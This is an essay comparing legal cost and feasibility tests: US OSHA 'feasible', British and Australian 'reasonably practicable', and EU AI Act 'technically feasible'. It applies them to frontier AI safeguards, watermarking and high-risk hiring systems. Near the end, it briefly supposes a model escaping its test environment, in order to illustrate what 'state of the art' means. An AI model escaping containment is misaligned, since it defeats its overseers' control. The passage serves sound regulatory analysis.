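Suppose an industry has annual revenue of $2 billion and annual profit of $120 million, and a ventilation rule would cost it $15 million a year. The cost is 0.75% of revenue, which is below the revenue threshold, but 12.5% of profit, which is above the profit threshold. OSHA therefore can't presume the rule is feasible and has to examine the market. If customers have few alternatives, a price rise of 0.75% will cover the cost. If cheap imports prevent any price rise, profit will fall to $105 million. The industry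 would probably survive in either case, so OSHA could still find the rule feasible.

Costs above a threshold are a reason to investigate, but they do not make a rule infeasible. The Research Triangle Institute estimated costs of 1.9 cents per dollar of yarn shipments, nearly twice the 1% threshold, but still thought the industry could cope.

### Why the test looks at the industry

One of the 40 plants in this example is old, with revenue of $50 million and profit of $300,000. The ventilation would cost it $600,000 a year. If it alone had to install the equipment, it could not raise its prices and would lose $300,000 a year. If every plant had to comply and prices rose by 0.75%, it would take in another $375,000 on the same sales and make a profit of $75,000.

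A Senate report, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted, observed that many employers could not invest in health and safety and "survive competitively, unless all are compelled to do so". Evidence that one firm cannot afford a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that its industry cannot, and a firm that cites its rivals as a reason not to act alone may have a good argument for a rule that binds them all.

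If the test applied to each firm separately, the least efficient plant could keep a lower standard of protection and undercut its competitors. Congress blocked one way this could happen when House and Senate negotiators agreed that economic hardship would not qualify a firm for a temporary variance. Congress instead offered small businesses loans to pay for compliance.

### Masur and Posner against Driesen

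In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) argue that the feasibility standard leads to both too much and too little regulation, has no normative justification and should have no place in government. Posner wrote in a 2009 blog post of the same title that it should appeal to neither supporters nor opponents of regulation. Waisman (2016) notes in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* that other scholars have made both complaints.

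The standard's leading defender is David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University. In *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005), he proposed what he calls the feasibility principle, under which regulators should limit serious hazards as strictly as they can without causing widespread plant closures. He answered Masur and Posner in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011).

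Masur and Posner first disagree with Driesen over what counts as too much or too little regulation. For Masur and Posner, there is too much when a rule's costs exceed its benefits, and too little when a rule whose benefits exceed its costs is not adopted. Driesen objects that this assumes cost-benefit analysis is superior, which is what they set out to prove. The objection is fair but limited, because a reader who doesn't share their theory may still think that a standard should take some account of how many people it saves.

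Driesen's best example concerns the distribution of costs. A rule would prevent one painful death from cancer at a cost of $10 million. In one version, the industry sells a million television sets a year and raises the price of each by $10. In another, much of the industry shuts down and 10,000 people lose their jobs. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only compliance spending gives the same result in both cases, and the rule would probably fail it because regulators usually value a life at less than $10 million. Driesen would adopt the rule in the first case, since nobody suffers noticeably from paying another $10 for a television, and thinks it reasonable to reject it in the second.

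Masur and Posner reply that a cost-benefit analysis can include the hardship of losing a job. Driesen answers that the analyst would then have to predict plant closures, and so would need to do a feasibility analysis as well. He also doubts that anyone can put a price on the loss of colleagues, identity and a sense of control. His argument is a good answer to the claim that cost-benefit analysis is simpler, but it does not show that ignoring the size of the benefits is right. The television example also works only if there is just one such rule. A hundred of them would add $1,000 to the price of a set, even though each would pass as trivial. Driesen partly concedes this when he recommends looking back at the cumulative cost of whole regulatory programmes.

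Plant closures are central to Driesen's case, but Masur and Posner doubt that they are a good measure of harm, because a firm may transfer workers from a closed plant to an open one, or dismiss people without closing anything. They add that any hardship is temporary. Driesen cites surveys from 2001 to 2007 in which closures accounted for 43% to 49% of job losses among long-term employees, and research finding that people remained less happy even after they found new work. He admits that counting closures misses some job losses, and suggests that agencies estimate those too.

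In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), Keating, another law professor, defends the standard without relying on closures. Keating argues that cost-benefit analysis treats society as one person trading a loss for a larger gain, when the worker who gets cancer and the customers who get cheaper televisions are different people. Serious injury also takes away basic abilities people need to run their own lives, and few benefits add to those abilities to a comparable degree. On this view, preventing such injuries should take priority over cheaper goods. Masur and Posner deny that feasibility analysis reflects moral duties of this kind. They have a point, because if safety takes priority over money, it is not obvious why it should give way to the survival of an industry. Driesen's argument helps answer this objection, since mass unemployment is also a severe harm to particular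 people.

The remaining dispute is about which method gives regulators clearer instructions. Masur and Posner's best example is the chromium limit of 5 micrograms. They criticise OSHA for not choosing the limit that might have produced the greatest net benefit. The table shows the net benefit under the most pessimistic and most optimistic estimates, calculated from the costs and benefits that Driesen takes from their article.

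| Limit (µg/m³) | Cost ($ million) | Benefit ($ million) | Net benefit, pessimistic | Net benefit, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,762–1,815 | 60–1,587 | −1,755 | −175 |
| 0.5 | 996–1,033 | 57–1,496 | −976 | +500 |
| 1 | 552–570 | 53–1,382 | −517 | +830 |
| 5 | 273–282 | 36–896 | −246 | +623 |
| 10 | 165–170 | 25–584 | −145 | +419 |
| 20 | 109–112 | 13–288 | −99 | +179 |

OSHA regulated too little if the optimistic estimates are right, since a limit of 1 would have been best, and too much if the pessimistic ones are right, since every limit would then cost more than it is worth. Masur and Posner conclude that the best limit probably lies between 1 and 10. Driesen replies that a tenfold range is little help to a regulator, whereas the feasibility analysis clearly supported 5, because anything stricter would destroy at least one industry and 5 would close few plants, if any. But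 the answer was clear partly because OSHA considered no limits between 1 and 5. Clear instructions are also less useful if they don't account for how many cancers each option prevents.

Both methods are open to manipulation. Masur and Posner note that a regulator can change the result of a feasibility analysis by redefining the industry. Driesen finds the same problem in a court ruling on asbestos. The judges first put the cost of a ban at roughly $2 million to $4 million per life saved, and later at $43 million to $76 million, because the second calculation covered only asbestos pipe. What counts as "widespread" is also a matter of judgment. In a rule for pulp and paper mills, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) preferred an option that would close two of 158 mills over options that would close four or nine. Driesen suggests that a legislature could fix a maximum percentage of closures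 in advance. Masur and Posner call such a figure arbitrary, and he replies that speed limits are arbitrary too.

### A rich industry with a small risk

Suppose an industry makes a profit of $30 billion a year on revenue of $100 billion, and one of its processes kills one worker every ten years. A safeguard that would prevent these deaths costs $900 million a year. That is 0.9% of revenue and 3% of profit, so the safeguard passes the economic screen, although it costs $9 billion for each life saved.

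The benzene threshold prevents this result only some of the time. If 50,000 workers are exposed throughout a 45-year career, 4.5 will die. That rate, about 0.1 per 1,000, is well below the Supreme Court's suggested benchmark of 1 per 1,000, so OSHA probably could not regulate. If the same deaths occur among only 2,000 workers, the risk to each is more than 2 per 1,000, and OSHA may require the safeguard at the same cost per life. Keating would not find this irrational, because each of the 2,000 workers faces a serious risk for other people's gain. Masur and Posner would consider it clear overregulation, since the same money could save far more lives elsewhere.

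### A loss-making industry with a catastrophic risk

Some frontier AI developers have large revenues but run operating losses because they spend heavily on computing. Suppose that four of them have combined annual revenue of $100 billion and together lose $5 billion a year. A safeguard that costs them a total of $800 million a year takes 0.8% of revenue, which is under the first threshold. The second half of the screen is useless because they have no profit to compare the cost with. A regulator would have to consider their long-term profitability and the reason for their losses instead. A current loss is weak evidence of infeasibility when it results from a decision to grow quickly, since investors who accept a loss of $5 billion in the hope of later profits would probably accept one of $5.8 billion.

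The regulator would also have to define the industry. Some technology companies that develop frontier models also have profitable advertising or cloud businesses, and if the regulator counts these, the safeguard may pass both halves of the screen. With so few firms, it is also hard to distinguish a marginal firm from its industry. Closing one textile mill among hundreds barely changes the market, but losing one AI developer out of four might count as damage to the competitive structure.

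The test's main weakness appears with a more expensive safeguard, because the test ignores how much harm the safeguard would prevent. Suppose that long delays for testing would cost the four developers $40 billion a year and remove a 1% annual chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected saving is $100 billion a year, so cost-benefit analysis would require the delays. Under an OSHA-style test, the developers could argue that the delays would bankrupt them all, and they would probably win if they proved it.

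Driesen's defence works less well for AI. He accepts lax rules for an industry that can't afford strict ones partly because many hazards are cumulative, so regulators can compensate by being stricter with other industries. Stricter rules for other industries would not offset a catastrophe caused by a single AI model. The loss of thousands of jobs is also not comparable to deaths on a very large scale.

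However, he considers putting human life first, even if an industry has to close, as rational as his own principle. He notes that the EPA must set national air quality standards to protect public health regardless of cost. A legislature that wanted the power to halt a catastrophic AI project would need wording of that kind. Senator Peter Dominick, who introduced the final version of OSHA's feasibility clause, wanted to stop the agency from pursuing absolute safety through "prohibition of the occupation itself".

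## "Reasonably practicable" in British, European and Australian law

In British law, an employer that must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" has to compare the cost of each safeguard with the risk it removes. This avoids one weakness of the feasibility test, which leaves out how much harm a safeguard would prevent.

### A death in a coal mine

The test comes from a 1949 ruling against the National Coal Board by the Court of Appeal in London. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary by a legal advice service, a mine worker died when a hidden defect made the side of an underground roadway fall. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in all its mines would cost too much, according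 to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010), a post on a safety law blog. But the question was only about the roads that needed support. More than half already had it, and the Board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support the one where the worker died.

Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has a defence if it shows that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. The lawyer Gordon Exall notes in *Reasonable practicability* that the owner must weigh them before the accident.

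Nobody made the computation in the Edwards case. Elliott and Appleby, a safety consultant and a solicitor, point out that Asquith acknowledged there was too little evidence of either the risk or the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not considered the question, so the passage that HSE quotes as the definition did not decide the case.

### The formula and its numbers

In HSE's version of the test, an employer must adopt a measure unless:

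cost > disproportion factor × value of the risk removed

An analyst values the risk removed by multiplying the number of deaths or injuries that the measure would prevent, on average, by a value for each. For deaths, British analysts use a standard figure called the value of preventing a fatality. Goodfellow (2025), in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*, puts it at £1,336,800 in 2003 and about £2 million today. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE takes to mean the same as "so far as is reasonably practicable".

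HSE has no algorithm for choosing the disproportion factor, and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance. Its ceiling of 3 for workers and its factor of 10 for high risks to the public date from its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where it also suggested 2 for low risks to the public. The factor rises with the risk to each person and the severity of a possible accident. UKOPA, the association of British pipeline operators, says in its slides (2006) that the factor is rarely more than about 30.

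Suppose a pipeline has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten people. A valve that removed this risk for 40 years would save 0.02 lives on average, worth £40,000. If the victims would be workers, a factor of 3 applies and the company must spend up to £120,000. If they would be neighbours and their risk counts as high, the factor is 10 and the limit is £400,000. A £200,000 valve is therefore compulsory only in the second case. A full analysis would also discount future costs and benefits. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits at an effective rate of only 1.5%, which favours safeguards that protect people for decades.

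HSE seldom needs the formula, because its *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors to start with recognised good practice. A firm that wants to do something else must show that its measures are at least as effective. A firm can't rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to undermine an existing standard. The formula matters most for technologies with the shortest safety records, because these are the least likely to have established good practice. Where there is none, a firm should follow whatever existing practice applies and then adopt any further measure that is not grossly disproportionate.

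HSE also limits the risks that a firm can justify by the cost of reducing them. HSE first developed its framework for nuclear power and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The framework divides risks into three bands. Risks in the lowest band are "broadly acceptable" and usually need no further action. In the middle band, a firm must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the top band, the firm must reduce the risk or stop the activity whatever the cost, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. As a guide, the top band starts at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. For an accident at a single site that would kill 50 or more people, it starts at 1 in 5,000 a year. These figures are HSE policy and do not appear in the 1974 Act.

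### How the test differs from "feasible" and from negligence

The same evidence can lead to different conclusions under American and British law. In the lead-exposure case, the D.C. Circuit let OSHA base a finding for the whole lead-refining industry on one plant that had nearly met the limit. HSE warns its inspectors against this kind of inference. If a few employers adopt a high standard because they want to be the best or have agreed it with their staff, inspectors should not enforce it on others until HSE has recognised it as good practice. HSE also accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, although a partial upgrade may be.

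The British test is therefore less useful for making a whole industry copy its best firm, although it can require safeguards that the industry can't afford. HSE reads it as stricter than ordinary negligence law, under which the injured person also has to prove that the employer was careless.

Some British regulations also impose a duty that applies when a risk cannot practicably be prevented. In *Whitehead v Trustees of the Chatsworth Settlement* (2012), the Court of Appeal ruled against a gamekeeper who fell from a wall with a loaded shotgun and shot himself in the leg. The rules on work equipment required his employer to take measures to prevent such risks or, if prevention was not reasonably practicable, to control them adequately. "Adequately" is defined only by the hazard and the degree of exposure, not by cost, although what is reasonably practicable still affects which kinds of measures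 the employer must use. In an earlier case under similar rules on hazardous substances, a hospital trust had given an employee powdered latex gloves that caused a serious skin reaction. The court held that the trust had failed to prevent the exposure and, alternatively, had failed to control it adequately, since vinyl gloves were available.

### Whether size and wealth count

A firm's finances don't change what is reasonably practicable. In a 1999 case about a small engineering company, the Court of Appeal said that a firm's size and "financial strength or weakness" cannot affect the care it must take. Otherwise people working for small firms would be in greater danger than those working for large ones. Under this rule, a start-up and a technology giant whose AI models posed the same risk would have to take the same precautions.

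Elliott and Appleby propose an exception for public bodies because the government sets their budgets. They argue that safety law can't sensibly require a hospital to spend money that Parliament has refused it. The 1999 ruling contains no such exception.

### The European Commission's challenge

In 1989 the European Community adopted a framework directive that requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Britain and Ireland had asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause during the negotiations but did not get one. Britain kept the phrase in its own law. The European Commission formally objected in 1997 and sued in 2005.

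The Commission feared that an employer could escape responsibility for an accident by proving that preventing it would have taken grossly disproportionate money, time or trouble. It cited the directive's preamble, which says that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". In its view, the only acceptable excuses were unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control and exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. *Health & Safety*, a note published by the law firm CMS before the judgment, warned that a British defeat could make gross disproportion irrelevant in prosecutions and threaten the wider use of ALARP.

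In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case against the British clause. It held that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk and could leave very small risks alone, but it had not clearly explained what the duty then required, apart from liability after an accident. The Commission bore the burden of proof and had not shown that the clause broke the directive.

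HSE's headline for the result, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), overstates it. The court found that the Commission had not proved its case, but did not rule that an employer may weigh money against safety under the directive. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) reports that the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, also recommended dismissing the case. But he thought the clause was incompatible with the directive if it gave employers a defence wider than technical infeasibility, a question the court left open.

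Trade union critics thought the clause was already doing harm. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, an article published by the union research institute ETUI-REHS before the judgment, describes two road workers who died when a 9.1-metre lighting tower touched power cables 7.5 metres above the ground. The courts acquitted their employer, which had trained them and put instructions on the tower. The article argues that shorter towers or a different site layout would have removed the danger, and that the judges never considered them. This is a strong criticism of how the courts applied the clause, but a weaker one of gross disproportion, since the article itself says the cost of prevention played no part in the case.

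Britain had also defended its system by pointing to its low accident rate. In response, the article cited an HSE report that estimated 1,300 accidents causing at least three days' absence per 100,000 workers, while employers had reported 412. Neither figure isolates the effect of the qualifier.

### Whether industry practice sets the standard

If a whole industry tolerates a risk, an employer may argue that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The UK Supreme Court considered this argument in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and 18 years of noise at about 85 decibels slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels but warned that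 this would not remove all risk.

The Court of Appeal had held her employer liable from 1978. It thought the burden of providing ear protectors was small compared with the risk, and that whether an official body considered the risk acceptable was irrelevant. The Supreme Court reversed this decision three to two. Lord Mance wrote that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, and that respectable general practice is "no more than a factor" in what is reasonably practicable. But the code here was official and clear. Average employers could rely on it until the late 1980s and then had until 1990 to provide protection.

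Lord Dyson added that a code may not protect an employer if heavy lobbying has lowered its standards or it has become scientifically outdated. The two dissenting judges thought that employers should have known by 1976 that noise below 90 decibels could cause damage, and that they could have provided ear protectors at reasonable cost. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, concludes that the decision effectively ended claims by workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels from 1978 to 1990.

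Two larger groups, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had to act by 1985, five years before average employers, because they understood by early 1983 that noise between 85 and 90 decibels would harm some workers. A firm's duty depends on its knowledge and not directly on its wealth, though large firms can afford to learn more. An AI developer whose own tests had revealed a danger would find it harder to rely on common practice. This could discourage firms from running such tests, though British law also requires employers to keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge.

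The Baker ruling also cast doubt on the word "grossly". The Court of Appeal had said that there must be at least a "substantial disproportion" before an employer could refuse a safeguard. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and said that the criteria for reasonable practicability largely match those for negligence. He didn't need to decide the point, but a 1954 case supported his view. A miner had died in a roof fall caused by a rare geological fault that nobody could have detected, and the House of Lords did not require the owner to prop every roof. Lord Reid noted that the props would have been expensive, would have given only partial protection and might have created a false sense of security.

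Elliott and Appleby conclude that HSE has no legal basis for insisting on gross disproportion. They would set an even lower standard in criminal cases, valuing a life at about £0.5 million instead of the £1.5 million they suggest for civil claims, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This argument is weak, since they acknowledge that the accused employer has to prove what was reasonably practicable. HSE still uses gross disproportion. An AI law that borrowed the phrase "reasonably practicable" without defining it would leave the courts to settle the same dispute.

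### Australia's definition

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most states and territories have adopted, defines "reasonably practicable" in section 18 as what a person can reasonably do at the time, after weighing all relevant matters. These include the likelihood of the risk, the degree of harm, what the person knows or ought reasonably to know about the risk and how to reduce it, and whether suitable ways to reduce it are available. The person considers cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk", only after assessing the risk and the available safeguards.

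This order prevents a firm from starting with its budget and considering only the safeguards that fit. The words "ought reasonably to know" stop it from relying on avoidable ignorance. The definition doesn't fully settle the British dispute, because "including" leaves room to argue that a smaller disproportion may sometimes be enough. Victoria, which kept its own law, also lists cost last but does not mention gross disproportion.

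### A tiny probability of an enormous harm

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing people they don't employ to health and safety risks. The wording isn't limited to factories and could conceivably cover an AI developer. But judging what is reasonably practicable requires estimating how likely the harm is, and nobody can do that reliably for an unprecedented disaster.

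Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer £500 million a year in delays and remove the risk of a disaster that would kill a million people. At £2 million per death, the harm is valued at £2 trillion. The table shows how much the developer would have to spend under different estimates of the annual probability.

| Annual probability of disaster | Value of the risk removed | Maximum required spending, factor 3 | Maximum required spending, factor 10 | Is the £500 million safeguard compulsory? |
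|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £20 billion | £60 billion | £200 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | £200 million | £600 million | £2 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 20,000 | £100 million | £300 million | £1 billion | Only with factor 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | £200,000 | £600,000 | £2 million | No |

The choice between factors of 3 and 10 matters only if the probability is between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 40,000. Outside that range, the outcome depends on the probability alone, and the highest estimate in the table is 100,000 times the lowest. A pipeline company can base its estimate on decades of leaks and explosions, but an AI developer has no comparable record, so whoever chooses the probability effectively decides the case.

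HSE's guidance helps only a little. It recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the firm varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes, and gives the analysis less weight if it does. This should stop a developer from relying on a single figure of 1 in 10 million, but the guidance doesn't specify which figure to use. Whether the risk counts as intolerable also depends on that figure. A 1 in 100 chance of disaster would be far above HSE's threshold for accidents that kill 50 or more people, and the developer would have to reduce the risk or stop, whereas a 1 in 10 million chance would be far below the threshold.

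The British approach would work best against a developer that had made no estimate, because the National Coal Board lost on that ground. A developer with a documented low estimate, similar to those of its competitors, would be in a stronger position after the Baker ruling. It could also cite a 2008 judgment in which Lord Hope said the 1974 Act does not cover risks that are "trivial or fanciful". To prevent these defences, a legislature could let a regulator set the probability that developers must use, or require particular safeguards against catastrophic risks without a cost test.

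## "Technically feasible" and "state of the art" in EU AI law

The EU AI Act uses "technically feasible" in two important duties. Article 50(2), on marking AI-made content, requires providers to take the cost of implementation into account, but Article 9(5), on high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, doesn't mention cost. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it has not yet ruled on either provision. For now, their likely meaning has to be inferred from official guidance, the drafting history and academic argument.

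### The Commission's reading of Article 50(2)

In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission treats a marking solution as technically feasible if providers can implement it with "currently available technology, methods, and engineering practices" in the technical architecture concerned. It calls feasibility an "objective notion" that does not depend on the resources of a particular provider. Providers can ignore solutions that aren't on the market and may consider cost.

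The Commission seems to intend regulators to compare the cost of a better mark with its benefit, not with the provider's budget. They can therefore count a provider's costs while ignoring its resources. The Commission says costs may be disproportionate when extra spending would do little more to help people recognise AI-made content. Its example is a navigation system built into a car. Whatever the carmaker's wealth, metadata marks, which are less robust, may be enough there if the car stops the output from leaving the vehicle. British safety law also counts cost and ignores wealth, but the Commission has set no counterpart to HSE's disproportion factor.

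A provider's size can still matter indirectly. Suppose a watermark costs €200,000 a year to run, however many people use the system. A provider with 50 million users pays less than half a cent per user, while one with 5,000 users pays €40. The smaller provider's output can also probably deceive far fewer people. It therefore has a better argument that the cost is disproportionate than a provider with a huge audience does, even if the larger one is short of money.

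The Commission's reading is much less demanding than a technology-forcing rule, because no provider has to develop a better watermark. Providers must adapt their solutions as the state of the art improves, so the duty becomes stricter when better watermarks reach the market. A provider that invents a more robust watermark and keeps it private might not have to use it, because the guidelines disregard individual capabilities and define the state of the art as accepted good practice. Under the British noise ruling, by contrast, employers who knew more than their competitors had to act sooner.

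The guidelines are not binding, which matters most for the exemptions they would allow. The Commission would let some technical documents go unmarked if only a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned will see them. It would also exempt unrecorded live content, for example in video games, if marking is infeasible and users know that AI made the content. These exemptions have little basis in the text of Article 50(2), which applies the feasibility qualifier only to the quality of the marking, so a provider that relies on them risks a stricter ruling in court.

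### A small firm that says it cannot watermark text

Suppose a company with ten employees and an annual turnover of €2 million sells a tool that writes advertising copy. It rents its language model from a larger developer and says it can't watermark the text.

Text is the hardest kind of content to watermark. A text watermark usually nudges the model's choice between suitable words in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Rewording weakens the pattern, and a short text may contain too little of it to detect. Robust solutions for text remain limited, according to *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*, a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

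The company's weakest argument is that it can't afford a watermark. The law firm Covington concluded from the draft guidelines that the Commission does not intend to let small providers claim infeasibility just because compliance is expensive, and the final guidelines keep the same wording. The cost is also unlikely to be disproportionate to the benefit, because advertising is aimed at the public.

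The company has a better argument that marking is infeasible if it receives only finished text from the developer, because it then can't change how the model chooses words. This limitation counts because the definition of feasibility refers to the technical architecture concerned. But the company may rely on a watermark the developer has already applied, if it meets the legal requirements. It could also log its output and let people check whether a text came from its tool. The Act's preamble lists logging as a possible technique, and logging requires no access to the model. The company would therefore struggle to justify selling unmarked text.

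The company's strongest argument is about how robust its text marks must be. The European Commission defines robustness as including resistance to "common alterations and adversarial attacks". If no available text mark survives thorough rewording, the company doesn't have to provide one that does. But it must still use the best feasible and proportionate approach, and replace it when a better one becomes good practice.

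The simplest way to show compliance is to follow the EU's code of practice on marking AI-made content, which came out on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, found it adequate in July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. A company that doesn't sign should explain how its own measures meet the law and compare them with those in the code, and it can expect more requests for information.

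The company's size matters more when an authority sets a fine. For most companies the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. This company could pay at most €60,000. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for the same breach.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

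Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks and reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal also required them to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this wording was unworkable because it did not let providers take cost into account. A provider can always add another safeguard, and the proposal gave no principled basis for deciding when to stop.

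Their main evidence came from medical devices, where EU law already used the same phrase. The international standard for device risk management had interpreted the phrase much like the British "as low as reasonably practicable". The Commission objected in 2010, and a later European version of the standard required manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". Certification bodies then reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

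This is good evidence that a strict phrase can lead firms to hide their cost calculations. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it doesn't show whether devices became more or less safe. The medical device rules now also define the duty to reduce risk so that manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. A surgeon's electrical cutting tool, for example, doesn't have to be made so weak that it no longer works. The 2021 AI proposal left out this definition.

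In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) read the proposal as requiring a repeated procedure. A provider whose language model produces toxic text might first retrain it, then add a filter, and finally warn users. After each round, the provider would check the residual risk and could stop once it was acceptable. If it could never make the risk acceptable, it would have to abandon the system. Schuett admitted that Article 9 did not say this expressly, but thought it followed from the procedure.

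Commentators disagree on whether a provider must keep reducing a risk once it is acceptable. On Schuett's reading, the provider need not, even if further safeguards are possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw a separate requirement to reduce risk as far as possible. The proposal's text supports them, because it listed that reduction among the things providers had to ensure. Schuett's stopping point is also vague, since the proposal did not define "acceptable". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that the Commission had still not published a specific method for calculating risk.

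### Whether cost counts for high-risk systems

The final Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development. The European Parliament had proposed this wording as part of a package that would have brought reasonableness into Article 9. From that package, legislators kept the requirement that providers adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures, but rejected the phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and the proposal to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits. The article also covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, a limit that came from the Council, which represents national governments.

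The simplest argument for excluding cost is that Article 50(2) mentions it and Article 9(5) does not. Justice Brennan reasoned similarly in the American cotton dust case. The word "technically" also supports excluding cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves thought Parliament's phrase would be workable only if courts read it in light of the reasonableness requirements around it, and legislators then removed two of those requirements.

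The argument for including cost relies on the words that stayed in the text. A very expensive safeguard that achieves almost nothing is arguably not "appropriate", and a risk that only such a safeguard could remove is arguably not one that the provider can "reasonably" eliminate. Some writers also appeal to proportionality, a general principle of EU law. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* explains that the EU treaties require legislators to keep financial burdens proportionate to their objectives. This requirement supports a moderate interpretation of an unclear duty, but it applies to legislators and doesn't give each provider a right to reject expensive safeguards.

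Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 400 qualified applicants a year. One design change would cost €100,000 a year and prevent 200 of the errors. Another would cost €4 million a year and prevent ten more. If cost is irrelevant, the provider must make both changes. If "appropriate" includes proportionality, the provider must make the first, at €500 per error prevented, but probably not the second, at €400,000. Either way, it must then show that the remaining 190 or 200 errors a year are an acceptable risk.

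The best reading is probably that cost cannot make a safeguard technically infeasible, but can sometimes make it inappropriate. A provider rejecting the second change would then have to defend the comparison openly instead of claiming that the change was impossible. The test may be applied more loosely in practice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist that quotes the legal test correctly but then calls for an explanation of why eliminating a risk is "not reasonably feasible". Replacing "technically" with "reasonably" would allow providers to consider cost when judging feasibility.

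Even a provider that proves infeasibility must add controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate, and must give the system's users the required information. Above all, the residual risk must be acceptable. If no feasible safeguard can achieve that, the provider should not sell the system. Article 9(5) is therefore stronger than its feasibility qualifier makes it look, but only if someone other than the provider checks what counts as acceptable.

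### Unfinished standards and later deadlines

European standards bodies are supposed to make these duties more precise. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has requested and accepted, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The relevant drafts are prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that neither was final in December 2025, and it relies on general international standards for risk management instead. Providers can't claim the presumption under either standard until the Commission accepts its final version.

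The Commission has, however, defined "state of the art" for the standards bodies. Its 2022 draft request described a developed stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings, which need not include experimental research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this definition so vague that it was circular, since it was unclear whether standards had to follow the state of the art or would define it. They suspected it meant little more than current good practice. The Commission's current version confirms this by adding that the capability must be "accepted as good practice in technology".

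This definition gives providers some certainty, but it lets industry heavily influence its own legal duty. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that most members of standards bodies come from the technology industry and have little experience of judging fundamental rights. If leading companies accept more risk, good practice may become less strict.

Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems and gave some existing generative systems four more months to comply.

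| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 50(2), systems first sold or used from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 9, systems for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

### Stronger definitions in the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

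The Code's safety and security chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, and so beyond the Article 50 definition. Suppose most developers use one method to stop a model from escaping its test environment, but recent research has produced a better method that few have adopted. The common method could count as the state of the art under the Article 50 guidelines, while the better one probably would under the Code.

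The Code also uses "appropriate" in a more demanding sense than the everyday one. It means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Signatories accept that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They therefore can't assume that common practice is enough, though they don't have to invent a particular technology.

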